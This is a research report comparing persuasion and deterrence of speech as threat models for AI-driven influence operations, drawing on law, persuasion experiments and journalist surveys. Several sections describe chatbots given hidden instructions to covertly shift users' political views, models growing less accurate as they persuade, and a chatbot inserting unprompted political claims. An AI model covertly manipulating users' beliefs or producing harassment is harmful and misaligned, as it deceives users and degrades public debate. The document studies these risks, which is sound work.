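# Chilling effects versus persuasion as a threat model for AI-driven influence

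## Two ways to influence a debate: changing minds and deterring speech

Someone can try to influence a public debate through persuasion or deterrence of expression. Persuasion uses messages to change what people believe or prefer. Deterrence of expression reduces what people say, without necessarily changing what they believe. Advertisers, for example, rely on persuasion. A crowd that harasses a journalist until she leaves social media has deterred her from speaking there, possibly without changing anyone's opinion.

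Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, makes it easier both to change minds and to deter speech. One operator can write thousands of tailored messages, run accounts that pass for people, and fabricate humiliating pictures of a named critic. Most research on AI and influence focuses on how this affects opinion. A smaller body of work, much of it from law and the study of censorship, gives reasons to examine its effects on speech as well.

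The disagreement is about threat models. A threat model describes who might harm whom, by what means, and how the harm comes about. Both models below apply to influence operations, which are coordinated, usually covert campaigns to shape public debate or the behaviour of people in it.

| | Persuasion | Deterrence of expression |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Governments, parties, companies or hired firms that want people to hold a view | The same actors, and also individuals with a grudge, who want a view to go unspoken |
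| On whom | A broad audience | People who speak, and others who watch what happens to them |
| Steps | Write messages, put them in front of the audience, win belief, wait for votes or other actions to follow | Pick a speaker or a topic, make speaking costly or pointless, wait for the speaker to withdraw and for others to notice |
| Harm | People act on beliefs that a hidden party gave them | Debate loses voices and information, and readers mistake what remains for general opinion |

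The main difference between changing minds and deterring speech is whether people have to believe the content. A lie persuades only if someone believes it, but a fake nude image can drive its subject offline even when every viewer knows it is fake.

### How persuasion became the usual model

In October 2021, OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together 30 experts to discuss what language models would do for propagandists. The resulting report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023), defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience. It divides an AI-driven operation into four steps: someone builds a capable model, the propagandist gets access to it, the text reaches people, and those people form beliefs.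 Intervention is possible at each step, with remedies ranging from usage restrictions to media literacy campaigns.

A campaign that frightens a reporter into closing her account does not fit this chain. It can work without anyone forming a political belief, and teaching the public to spot falsehoods would not help the reporter much. Goldstein and colleagues described private online harassment and state violence against online opponents as forms of digital repression, but left both outside their scope. This kept a long report manageable and was not a finding that harassment matters less. Their examples still include some silencing. In 2021, Twitter removed a campaign supporting Tanzania's government whose operators had filed false copyright complaints against activists' accounts, a tactic that can take critics offline without persuading any voters.

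*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post from the GPT-3 era, is entirely about belief. Its test for "highly competent persuasion" imagines a person who knows that an AI may be lying, talks to it for as long as she likes, and has about a 50% chance of coming away trusting it more than her other sources. The post gave a 15% chance that this would be possible at least a year before AI could plan over long horizons, and 30% each for two milder versions, a companion and an assistant that shape their users' opinions. It called these numbers "very made-up". The harm it warned of was that ideologies that spread aggressively would stop losing adherents, with stable authoritarianism as the extreme case.

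The post also contains a practical reason why persuasion attracts attention, which is that it is easy to measure. A developer can let someone talk to the system, then ask what they think. By the post's arithmetic, $100 million in wages at $20 an hour would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations to train on. Experimenters can likewise survey people, show them messages and survey them again. Silence is harder to study because researchers have to find out what somebody would have written. The ease of measuring persuasion probably explains part of the persuasion model's popularity, though nobody seems to have tested that.

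### The chilling effect, from libel law to social norms

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful expression because they fear the consequences. It leads individuals to self-censor, which means withholding something they would otherwise have said.

The idea comes from American law. The legal scholar Paul Freund used the phrase in 1951 (Penney, 2022, *Understanding Chilling Effects*), and the US Supreme Court took it up in cases about anti-communist statutes. Justice William Brennan gave the classic statement in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). He reasoned that if critics of officials had to prove every factual claim or face almost unlimited libel damages, they would hold back even true statements for fear that they could not prove them in court or afford to try.

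Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, turned this into a theory. He argued that courts make mistakes and lawsuits cost money, so a rational speaker who knows her words are lawful must still consider the chance that a court will rule against her. Some people who would have won therefore never speak. Schauer regarded the subject as a "branch of decision theory". He also distinguished the invidious chilling of protected speech from benign deterrence, in which a law discourages what it aims to discourage.

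The legal concept of a chilling effect fits AI-driven attacks badly in two ways. First, it assumes that a government is responsible. Youn (2013) gives the First Amendment definition, under which a governmental action indirectly deters a speaker, but an anonymous harasser may have no government behind him, or one that denies its involvement. Second, it is unclear how chilling must be proved. *Chill*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, shows that the Supreme Court has never settled how much evidence is enough. In *Laird v. Tatum* the Court turned away people who said that army surveillance had chilled them, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) it turned away lawyers and journalists who feared interception of their calls. Yet in *Meese v. Keene* it allowed a film exhibitor to sue because he could point to likely damage to his reputation and his chances of re-election. Researchers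 who study harassment face a similar question about how far to trust people's own reports of fear.

Penney thinks Schauer is wrong about the psychology. Experiments give little support to the idea that people weigh legal risks before they speak, and people often do not know the law. He proposes instead that a chilling effect is an act of conformity. An unclear law or the sense of being watched makes people unsure how to act, so they do what they think others in their position would do. On this account, chilled people often keep talking but say safer, blander things, closer to what the group seems to approve. Where the group's norm is abuse, conformity can make them more abusive.

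Penney's book *Chilling Effects* (2025) extends the argument to technology and to state and corporate power. In *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (Hendrix, 2026), he listed four factors that aggravate chilling effects: observation, uncertainty, personal threat, and the power or authority of whoever makes the threat. AI makes personal threats easier to produce, since a model can work a target's name, employer and family into every message. It also adds uncertainty about who is behind an account. But it gives an anonymous account no authority, so Penney's argument implies that the same message should frighten people more when they suspect a state is behind it.

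Penney bases his claim that personal threats chill speech most on his own survey, in which respondents considered a vague internet statute, government surveillance, and a legal threat addressed to them personally. The statute chilled speech least and the personal threat most. He draws a curve through these results, but a quadratic curve can match any three group averages exactly, so its shape adds nothing to the ranking. The scenarios also differ in more than how personal they are, since a legal threat in one's inbox is more alarming than a notice about monitoring. The ranking is still plausible, and it matters for AI-driven influence because personalisation used to require human labour.

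### Four routes to silence

The most obvious way to deter speech is to make people fear attack. An attack may silence witnesses as well as its target. AI adds synthetic harassment, which is abuse that AI produces or carries out and that looks like spontaneous anger from many people. *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert, 2025) lists job loss, ostracism and violence alongside legal sanctions as harms people may fear. It reports an August 2025 survey of 813 people in the United States for the Freedom Forum, a free-speech foundation, in which 65% said they were afraid to speak freely. Their most common reasons were violence (42%), tension with family and friends (37%) and how others would perceive them (33%). Among Gen Z respondents, 82% said they did not speak freely, compared with 58% of baby boomers. These self-reported figures do not show how much anyone left unsaid, or how much of the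 fear has to do with organised attacks.

Harassment can deter people from speaking by tiring them out, even if it doesn't frighten them. Someone who receives hundreds of hostile replies may believe none of the threats but still have to read, block, report and explain. After some weeks of this, discussing the topic no longer seems worth the time. Machine-written abuse suits this purpose well because it has to be persistent but not clever.

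People also keep quiet when they think they are in the minority, because they fear standing alone. Their silence makes the minority look even smaller, so more of its members fall silent. Researchers call this a "spiral of silence". An AI swarm, a group of many AI-run accounts with lasting identities that coordinate and adapt towards a shared aim, could start this spiral by faking a majority. This tactic combines the two threat models, because it deters speech by changing people's beliefs about what others think, without having to change their views on the issue itself. It also depends on the accounts passing as real people, so exposing them should help more here than against threats of violence.

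In *Censored* (2018), her book on China's internet, the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes three methods of censorship. Fear means punishing people for speaking or reading, friction means making information slow or tiresome to reach, and flooding means drowning out speech with a mass of other content instead of answering or banning it. Fear works only if people know about the punishment, but visible punishment can draw attention and anger. In Roberts's account, the Chinese state therefore uses fear mainly against journalists, activists and other prominent people and relies on friction and flooding for everyone else.

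Tim Wu (2017), in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?*, applied a similar idea to American law. Free-speech doctrine developed when speech was scarce and a government could suppress it at the source. Wu argued that attention is now scarce instead, and that speech can be used to censor, through troll armies and floods of distracting material. The doctrine offers little protection against either method because it only restrains the state from banning speech, and both methods work by adding speech.

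The best-known evidence on flooding comes from Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2017), who used leaked emails from a local propaganda office in China to identify tens of thousands of posts that government workers had written while posing as ordinary users. From these they estimated a national total of about 448 million posts a year. The workers mostly praised the country and changed the subject, posting in bursts when discussion might have turned into protest. They mostly did not argue with the government's critics, as observers had generally assumed they would. *Risks from AI persuasion* mentions the same workforce as people paid to improve sentiment towards the party, and calls the job "very ripe" for automation. If King, Pan and Roberts read the posts correctly, automation would mainly supply distraction. However, they studied the posts' content and timing and did not measure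 their effect on readers.

Flooding has always had some place in the persuasion literature. Goldstein and colleagues count distraction among the aims of influence operations and note that it works without convincing anyone. Flooding is not strictly a chilling effect either, because no one has to be afraid. A speaker may carry on unheard for months before giving up.

### A rule for deciding whether to speak

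Schauer's decision theory fits on one line. Let B be the benefit a person expects from speaking, p the chance that speaking will bring an attack, and H the harm such an attack would do. The person speaks if

B > p × H.

In an invented example, a doctor considers posting about conditions at her hospital. The post is worth 10 units to her (B), and an attack would do her 200 units of harm (H). If she puts the chance of attack at 3%, the expected harm is 6, so she posts. At 6%, the expected harm is 12, so she stays silent, even though she puts her chance of escaping attack at 94%. The threshold is B/H, here 5%, and her opinion of the hospital is the same on either side of it.

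Cheaper attacks raise p for witnesses as well as targets. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people criticise an organisation and someone spends 300 on harassing them. At 10 per attack, that budget covers 30 critics, so p is 3%. If AI halves the cost, the same budget covers 60, and p rises to 6% for all 1,000, including the 940 who are not attacked. Real people differ in B and H, so those nearest their tipping point would leave first. Their departure would raise p for the rest. With 600 critics left, even the original 30 attacks would make p 5%.

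Witnesses do not know the true p, so they estimate it from what they see happen to others. When harassment took human effort, obscure people could reassure themselves that nobody would bother to target them, and they were often right. An attacker whose software picks targets and writes the abuse has no reason to skip obscure people.

The other routes to silence fit the same rule with small changes. Flooding lowers B, because fewer people will notice the post. If the doctor's benefit falls from 10 to 5, she stays silent even at a 3% risk. Fatigue subtracts a fixed amount from B each time she speaks. Standing alone raises H, because an attack does more damage to someone nobody defends.

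Whether cheap attacks silence more people also depends on H, which could fall. When everybody knows that a thousand angry messages may come from one laptop, employers may ignore them and targets may not be bothered. If p doubles while H halves, p × H is unchanged and the doctor still posts. This seems the most serious objection to the idea that cheap AI attacks will silence people on a large scale. It applies more strongly to insults and fake outrage than to a published home address, a convincing sexual image, or a threat from a government that can reach the target's relatives, because those can do harm even if nobody believes the crowd is real.

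Penney's criticism applies to the rule too. Few people calculate the consequences before they act, and one research review he cites found the effects of criminal deterrence "modest to negligible". But he allows that deterrence works better when punishment is intense, close and likely to come soon, and he thinks targeted online abuse meets those conditions. The rule is therefore better at predicting which way people's behavior will shift when attacks become easier than at predicting what one person will do.

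### What evidence would favour each model

The comparison depends on how many people an operation affects, how large the effect on each person is, how long it lasts, and what it costs the attacker. Persuasion starts with an advantage in numbers, because a message can reach millions of people and a shift of one percentage point can decide a close election. Attacks reach few people directly, so deterrence depends heavily on how they affect people who witness them. If only the targets fall silent, the harm to them may be grave while the effect on public debate stays small, unless a target knows something that nobody else can report.

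The persuasion model would be supported if campaigns cheap enough to repeat changed opinions for weeks or months, and if people who witnessed attacks kept posting. The deterrence model would be supported if witnesses said less than similar people who saw no attack, were still saying less months later, and the attacker had spent little to produce that effect. Clicks and shares can't establish either model. Goldstein and colleagues call them inadequate measures of influence, and these metrics reveal even less about people who have stopped writing.

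The four quantities do not combine into a single score. Persuasion researchers measure percentage-point changes in opinion, while researchers on silencing count lost posts, closed accounts or people who leave a profession. There is no common unit for comparing a thousand readers who shift slightly with one investigative reporter who quits, so anyone who ranks the two dangers has to choose how to weigh them and should state that choice.

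Eric Posner, a law professor sceptical of claims about surveillance, pointed out in 2013 that Americans had not become less politically active during twelve years of expanding surveillance. Penney answers that a chilled public may talk as much as before but say safer things. He may well be right, but his answer makes the theory harder to test. If silence, bland speech and, in some groups, abuse all count as conformity, almost any result can confirm the theory. A fair test would have to establish the group's norm beforehand, then check whether people who saw an attack moved towards it.

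### When silence is a gain

Not all self-censorship is harmful. Nobody is worse off when a man decides not to send a rape threat. Such threats are generally unlawful, so deterring them does not count as a chilling effect, but deterring lawful abuse often does. As Norton (2025) observes in *Fear and Free Speech*, speakers who fear punishment say less, and so do people who fear that a speaker will physically harm them. A rule that deters harassers may therefore lead more people to speak in a forum. Penney's survey provides some tentative evidence for this, since many respondents said its statute against online harassment would have a beneficial effect.

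Whether a fall in the number of posts is harmful depends on who stopped posting and what they would have said. Penney's rough tests are that a chilling effect is worse when it affects many people at once or marginalised groups, and when it comes from an authoritarian state or an unaccountable company rather than a democratically enacted law.

These tests work well enough for a covert campaign against dissidents, but they are less useful when citizens openly punish one another for their opinions. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, people called on employers to dismiss those who had criticised his views or celebrated his death, and some of those people lost work. Calvert regards the result as a chilling effect, but the calls for dismissal were also lawful speech, and the people making them thought they were discouraging something vile. A company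 that wants to stop its AI from helping to silence people will face the same problem, because a user who asks for help with fifty angry letters to an employer may be organising a boycott or a harassment campaign.

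## How well AI persuades, and what covert campaigns have achieved

There is now very good evidence that when researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot set up to change their minds, it often does. It is much less clear how often people have such conversations without being paid, or whether covert campaigns have ever changed many minds.

Persuasive capability is how far a message or conversation moves someone who pays attention to it. Persuasive reach is how many people pay attention, and how often. Reach is the third step and belief the fourth in the four-step chain that Goldstein and colleagues drew up, and most experiments test belief without testing the earlier steps.

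### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

The best evidence on capability comes from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

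The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders. They held a three-week tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. The third experiment used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically already held about 10,000 conversations each.

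| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and none was above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people.

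During coaching, the debaters could read the AI's instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which was within the margin of error.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up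 was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume, which requires people who will read long replies. A fake account that leaves two-line comments under strangers' posts loses most of that advantage, however good its model is.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. It compared the model Claude Opus 4.6 with eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Relative to the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Real donations are better evidence than survey answers, but participants were giving from a small windfall they had received minutes earlier. Large or recurring donations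 might be harder to win. The canvassers also had to type, and Hackenburg and colleagues allow that people may do better or worse when they can speak face to face.

### What makes a model persuasive, and how long the effect lasts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults that compared 19 models on 707 political issues. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to appeal to morality or use storytelling, and 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

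Extra training produced the largest gains, up to 51%. The most successful method used a second model, trained on past conversations, to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore does not need a leading company's best model or the company's permission.

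Personalising messages with information about participants' views, and in some versions their age, politics and other characteristics, increased persuasion by an average of only 0.43 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from interactive conversation, which conflicts with the British results. The size of the British experiments is a reason to trust them more on that point.

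The weak result for personalised persuasion contrasts with Penney's survey, in which personal threats chilled speech most. If both findings hold, details about someone's life are more useful for frightening them than for convincing them. This is only a reasonable guess, because the two studies measured very different things.

Models also became somewhat less accurate as they became more persuasive. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that checkers rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the falsehoods may have been a by-product, since telling another model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

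Opinions about candidates move less than opinions about policies. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, discussed in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science in Poland, the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3 points, and the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9. These shifts are small next to the double-digit shifts on policy, though Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

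Models have also become more persuasive relative to campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that two Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign videos. Less than a year later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

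AI's persuasive effect shrinks over time, but part of it can remain for at least a month. After a month, 36–42% of the effect remained in the 2025 British experiments and about a third in the candidate experiment. More than half remained after five weeks in an immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues. The longest follow-up was in the 2026 contest between AI and experts. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

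These numbers support the persuasion model, since a single short conversation can still have some effect most of a year later, though most of the effect disappears. The remaining effect may be that people doubt their views rather than change them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a preprint on housing, immigration and economic policy, found that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days but did not increase it when the AI argued on their side.

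### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot that had to hide its purpose and wait for a chance to persuade people. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and other standard features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

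For eight weeks, the covert group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could do this only when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

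Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.49. When the researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in a hypothetical referendum, the covert campaign shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert effect on the referendum question alone could be zero. The effect on the broader three-question scale was only just statistically significant. The hidden instructions probably had a small effect, and the researchers had chosen the issue because few Americans hold firm views about it.

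### Where the other 20 points went

Low reach explains part of the gap. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the service, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who encountered the intended argument. Being in the covert group raised the chance of encountering it by 51 percentage points, so the effect per person reached was 0.094 scale points, about twice the average for the whole group. That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so something other than reach must explain the remaining factor of about five.

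The amount of argument probably explains some of this. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. A model that mentions an idea in passing cannot make dozens of factual claims, which seemed to be what made AI so persuasive against the debaters. But participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and their opinions moved no further.

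Timing also affects the comparison, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, at its height, while a covert mention could be weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect per person reached was about two-fifths of the open conversation's. This is only suggestive, because the participants' own behaviour determined who was in that group. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted. The other follow-up studies suggest that the effect would have shrunk considerably.

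A hidden agenda can work reasonably well once people are talking about the right subject, so secrecy does not seem to be the main obstacle. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and for some of them the chatbot had hidden instructions to present social media favourably. This moved opinion about five times as much as the basic income campaign did, in standardised terms, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

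The covert campaign also had a commercial downside. Users in that group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They had agreed to take part in a study that might include persuasive material, so they may have been more alert than ordinary customers. But a determined company could go beyond editing the instructions and train the model to be persuasive, which Velez and colleagues did not test.

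### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

The best-known covert campaign on social media predates these models. During the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined repeated surveys of 1,496 US users with records of the posts in their feeds.

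By their rough estimate, 32 million Americans may have seen at least one post from these accounts in the eight months before the election, but most of them saw very few. Just 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for 98%. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations.

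Eady and colleagues then compared respondents' views on eight issues, and their preference between the candidates, before and after months of campaigning. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and any change in opinion, polarisation or voting. The estimated association with voting for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

This is good evidence against a large effect on attitudes and weaker evidence against a small one. For nearly every issue, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary). The open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and an effect of that size would have shown up. The covert conversation moved it by 0.034, and an effect that small could easily have been missed. The study was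 also observational, so it cannot establish cause, and it recorded which posts appeared in a feed, not which ones people read.

The study by Eady and colleagues covered only Twitter. Its outcomes did not include how much people posted, so it does little to show whether the Russian accounts deterred anyone from speaking. Eady and colleagues also warn that the wider Russian campaign may have worked in other ways, including through the alarm it caused once Americans learned of it. Simon raises a similar concern about AI in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*. He thinks AI is unlikely to swing elections soon but could steadily erode trust in institutions.

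### From the laboratory to the field

A persuader outside the laboratory needs people's attention, their willingness to listen, and usually the chance to speak to them again. Laboratory experiments provide the first two by design. A rough way to see what difference this makes is to multiply:

average change in the population = share of people who engage × effect on each of them × fraction of the effect that lasts.

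A modest gain in reach can shift average opinion more than a large gain in persuasiveness. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation like those in the 2026 British experiments, with an immediate effect of 12.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would shift by about 0.13 points that day, and about 0.02 points of that shift would remain five to ten months later. A message a tenth as persuasive would have the same effect if it reached ten voters in a hundred and its effect lasted as long.

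Using a simulation that included the cost of reaching people, Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter would cost $48–$74 with a chatbot and about $100 with conventional campaigning. However, they concluded that campaigns could scale up conventional methods much more easily. A chatbot needs people to reply, which takes more effort than leaving the television on during an advertisement. The newer models' advantage over advertisements should make each conversation more valuable, but it does not get more people to start one.

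The listener's attitude toward the AI also matters. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most studies expose people to AI persuasion without asking whether they regard it as legitimate. Participants in the candidate experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them and talked to it anyway, according to Nature Asia (2025), but voters with no reason to stay could leave. Suspicion can also make the AI less persuasive to those who do stay. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

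Because effects fade, a campaign would also have to reach people again, perhaps shortly before a vote. It is still unknown whether several open conversations would persuade people more than one would, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. The weekly surveys in the basic income experiment showed no clear sign that the effects of covert mentions accumulated.

These problems are easier for someone who wants to silence a critic. The critic has a strong reason to read messages about herself, she does not have to be a willing participant, and the harasser can contact her as often as the platform allows. The harasser also needs to reach only her, unless the aim is to silence witnesses too.

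### Chatbots that already have an audience

The failure of some Russian accounts on Twitter may be a poor guide to how well a chatbot company could influence its users. Fake accounts have to compete for attention, but more than a billion people already use chatbots and bring their own questions to them.

People ask chatbots about politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* cites press reports of Americans who photographed their ballots and asked a chatbot for help filling them out. Its own analysis found that people mostly ask Claude for political information rather than recommendations, and do so more as elections approach. People who ask only for information may still be persuaded, because these models persuade by supplying it.

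The basic income experiment is the closest test of this reply, and it supports only part of it. The chatbot's regular users had been using it for a month, but it still rarely had a chance to present its argument. People who turn to a chatbot for recipes or spreadsheets may not give it the same attention on policy. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, showing that in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

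Even a small share of chatbot conversations can be a large number. If a billion people each had ten conversations a week, and 0.5% concerned elections, that would be 50 million election conversations a week. The usage figures are invented, and the 0.5% comes from one country shortly before an election. Still, a company that slanted only those answers could give long, detailed replies to people who had asked for them. It would not need to insert a sentence about basic income into a chat about rent, which is the kind of influence the experiment mostly measured. Velez and colleagues respond that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. That seems likely for enthusiasts, but less likely for someone puzzled by a ballot measure the night before a vote.

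A slant of this kind would show in the chatbot's answers, so outsiders can look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly and comparing the results. Crude attempts are easy to spot. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and newspapers soon reported it. A mild slant on a few local issues would be much harder to catch.

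Far fewer people can also use this route than can use fake accounts, because it requires control over the chatbot or over someone who runs it. Outsiders could try to plant material in the sources that chatbots search, but the basic income experiment did not cover this method. A propagandist who only uses ChatGPT to write posts does not gain its audience and still has to find readers.

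## What targets say: surveys of women journalists and other public figures

Researchers can test persuasion by randomly assigning people to read a message, but they can't ethically test deterrence by sending journalists rape threats. Much of the evidence on deterrence therefore comes from surveys of people who have already been attacked, many of whom say they now censor themselves. Their answers are weak evidence of how common self-censorship is, and even weaker evidence of how much AI contributes to it.

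### Who answered

The most widely quoted figures come from a 2025 survey that UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned from a team led by the journalism researcher Julie Posetti. The agency has published two reports on it, both called *Tipping point*. The first (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, December 2025) covers how much abuse women faced, how often it spread offline and whether it involved AI. The second (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, April 2026) covers image-based abuse, mental health, self-censorship and legal action.

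The team modelled its questions on a 2020 survey by the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ), published by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency. According to ICFJ's *Global Trends in Online Violence Against Women Journalists*, 901 journalists from 125 countries took part. The researchers also analysed more than 2.5 million posts directed at Maria Ressa in the Philippines and Carole Cadwalladr in Britain, to check journalists' accounts against records of abuse. The *Tipping point* reports contain no similar check.

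Between 27 August and 13 November 2025, Posetti's team circulated the new questionnaire in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish through the networks of UN Women, UNESCO, ICFJ and groups that work on gender equality and press safety. Recipients could pass it on. The team also invited participants from 2020 who had agreed to help with future research. It received 1,588 valid responses and analysed the 874 from people who had answered all the key questions. These respondents included 641 women, from 119 countries, and 210 men. Neither report gives the men's answers, so readers can't tell from them whether women hold back more than men in the same jobs.

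Recruiting this way made sense because an open link to a survey about online abuse would attract trolls. But nobody knows how many women saw the invitation, or how those who answered differ from those who didn't. Both reports warn that the results are "not generalizable", though Posetti and colleagues think many of the patterns may apply more widely. The press release, UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026), omits this warning and opens by stating that nearly half of women journalists self-censor on social media. Blackburn (2025), in *UN agency reports rise in violence against women journalists and activists*, put the number of participants at more than 6,900, over ten times the number of women whose answers the team analysed.

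### What the percentages count

Women answering the questionnaire ticked all the reactions to online violence that applied to them from a list. Overall, 41% ticked self-censorship on social media and 19% self-censorship at work. The figures were 45% and 22% among journalists and media workers, and highest among writers and other public communicators, at 50% and 26%.

These are percentages of the 351 journalists (of 354 in the sample) who answered the question about reactions, including those who had not been abused. Only 75% of journalists said they had experienced abuse in the course of their work. If everyone who self-censored belonged to that 75%, about 60% of the journalists who had experienced abuse were self-censoring. The April report is inconsistent about a similar figure, the 25% of women who had gone to the police. In one place it describes them as a quarter of those who had experienced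 online violence, and in another as a quarter of all respondents.

At least half of the journalists who self-censored on social media did not report doing so at work. Some of them may have stopped posting opinions while publishing the same journalism as before, which would be a smaller loss to the public. For others, the abuse affected their reporting. An Indian environmental journalist wrote that thousands of WhatsApp messages had spread false allegations about her, that local political activists had then confronted her relatives, and that she had begun to withdraw from investigative work. None of what she described required AI. Her account also shows that an attack can do serious harm when only a few people near the target believe it.

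The survey did not measure how much anyone left out, so a woman who deletes one joke a year and a woman who abandons a corruption story can give the same answer.

### Whether self-censorship has risen

The 2020 survey covered only journalists, so comparisons over time are limited to them.

| Women journalists and media workers who said they had: | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced online violence in their work | 73% | 75% |
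| Self-censored on social media in response | 30% | 45% |
| Experienced offline attacks or abuse linked to online violence | 20% | 42% |
| Reported online violence to the police | 11% | 22% |
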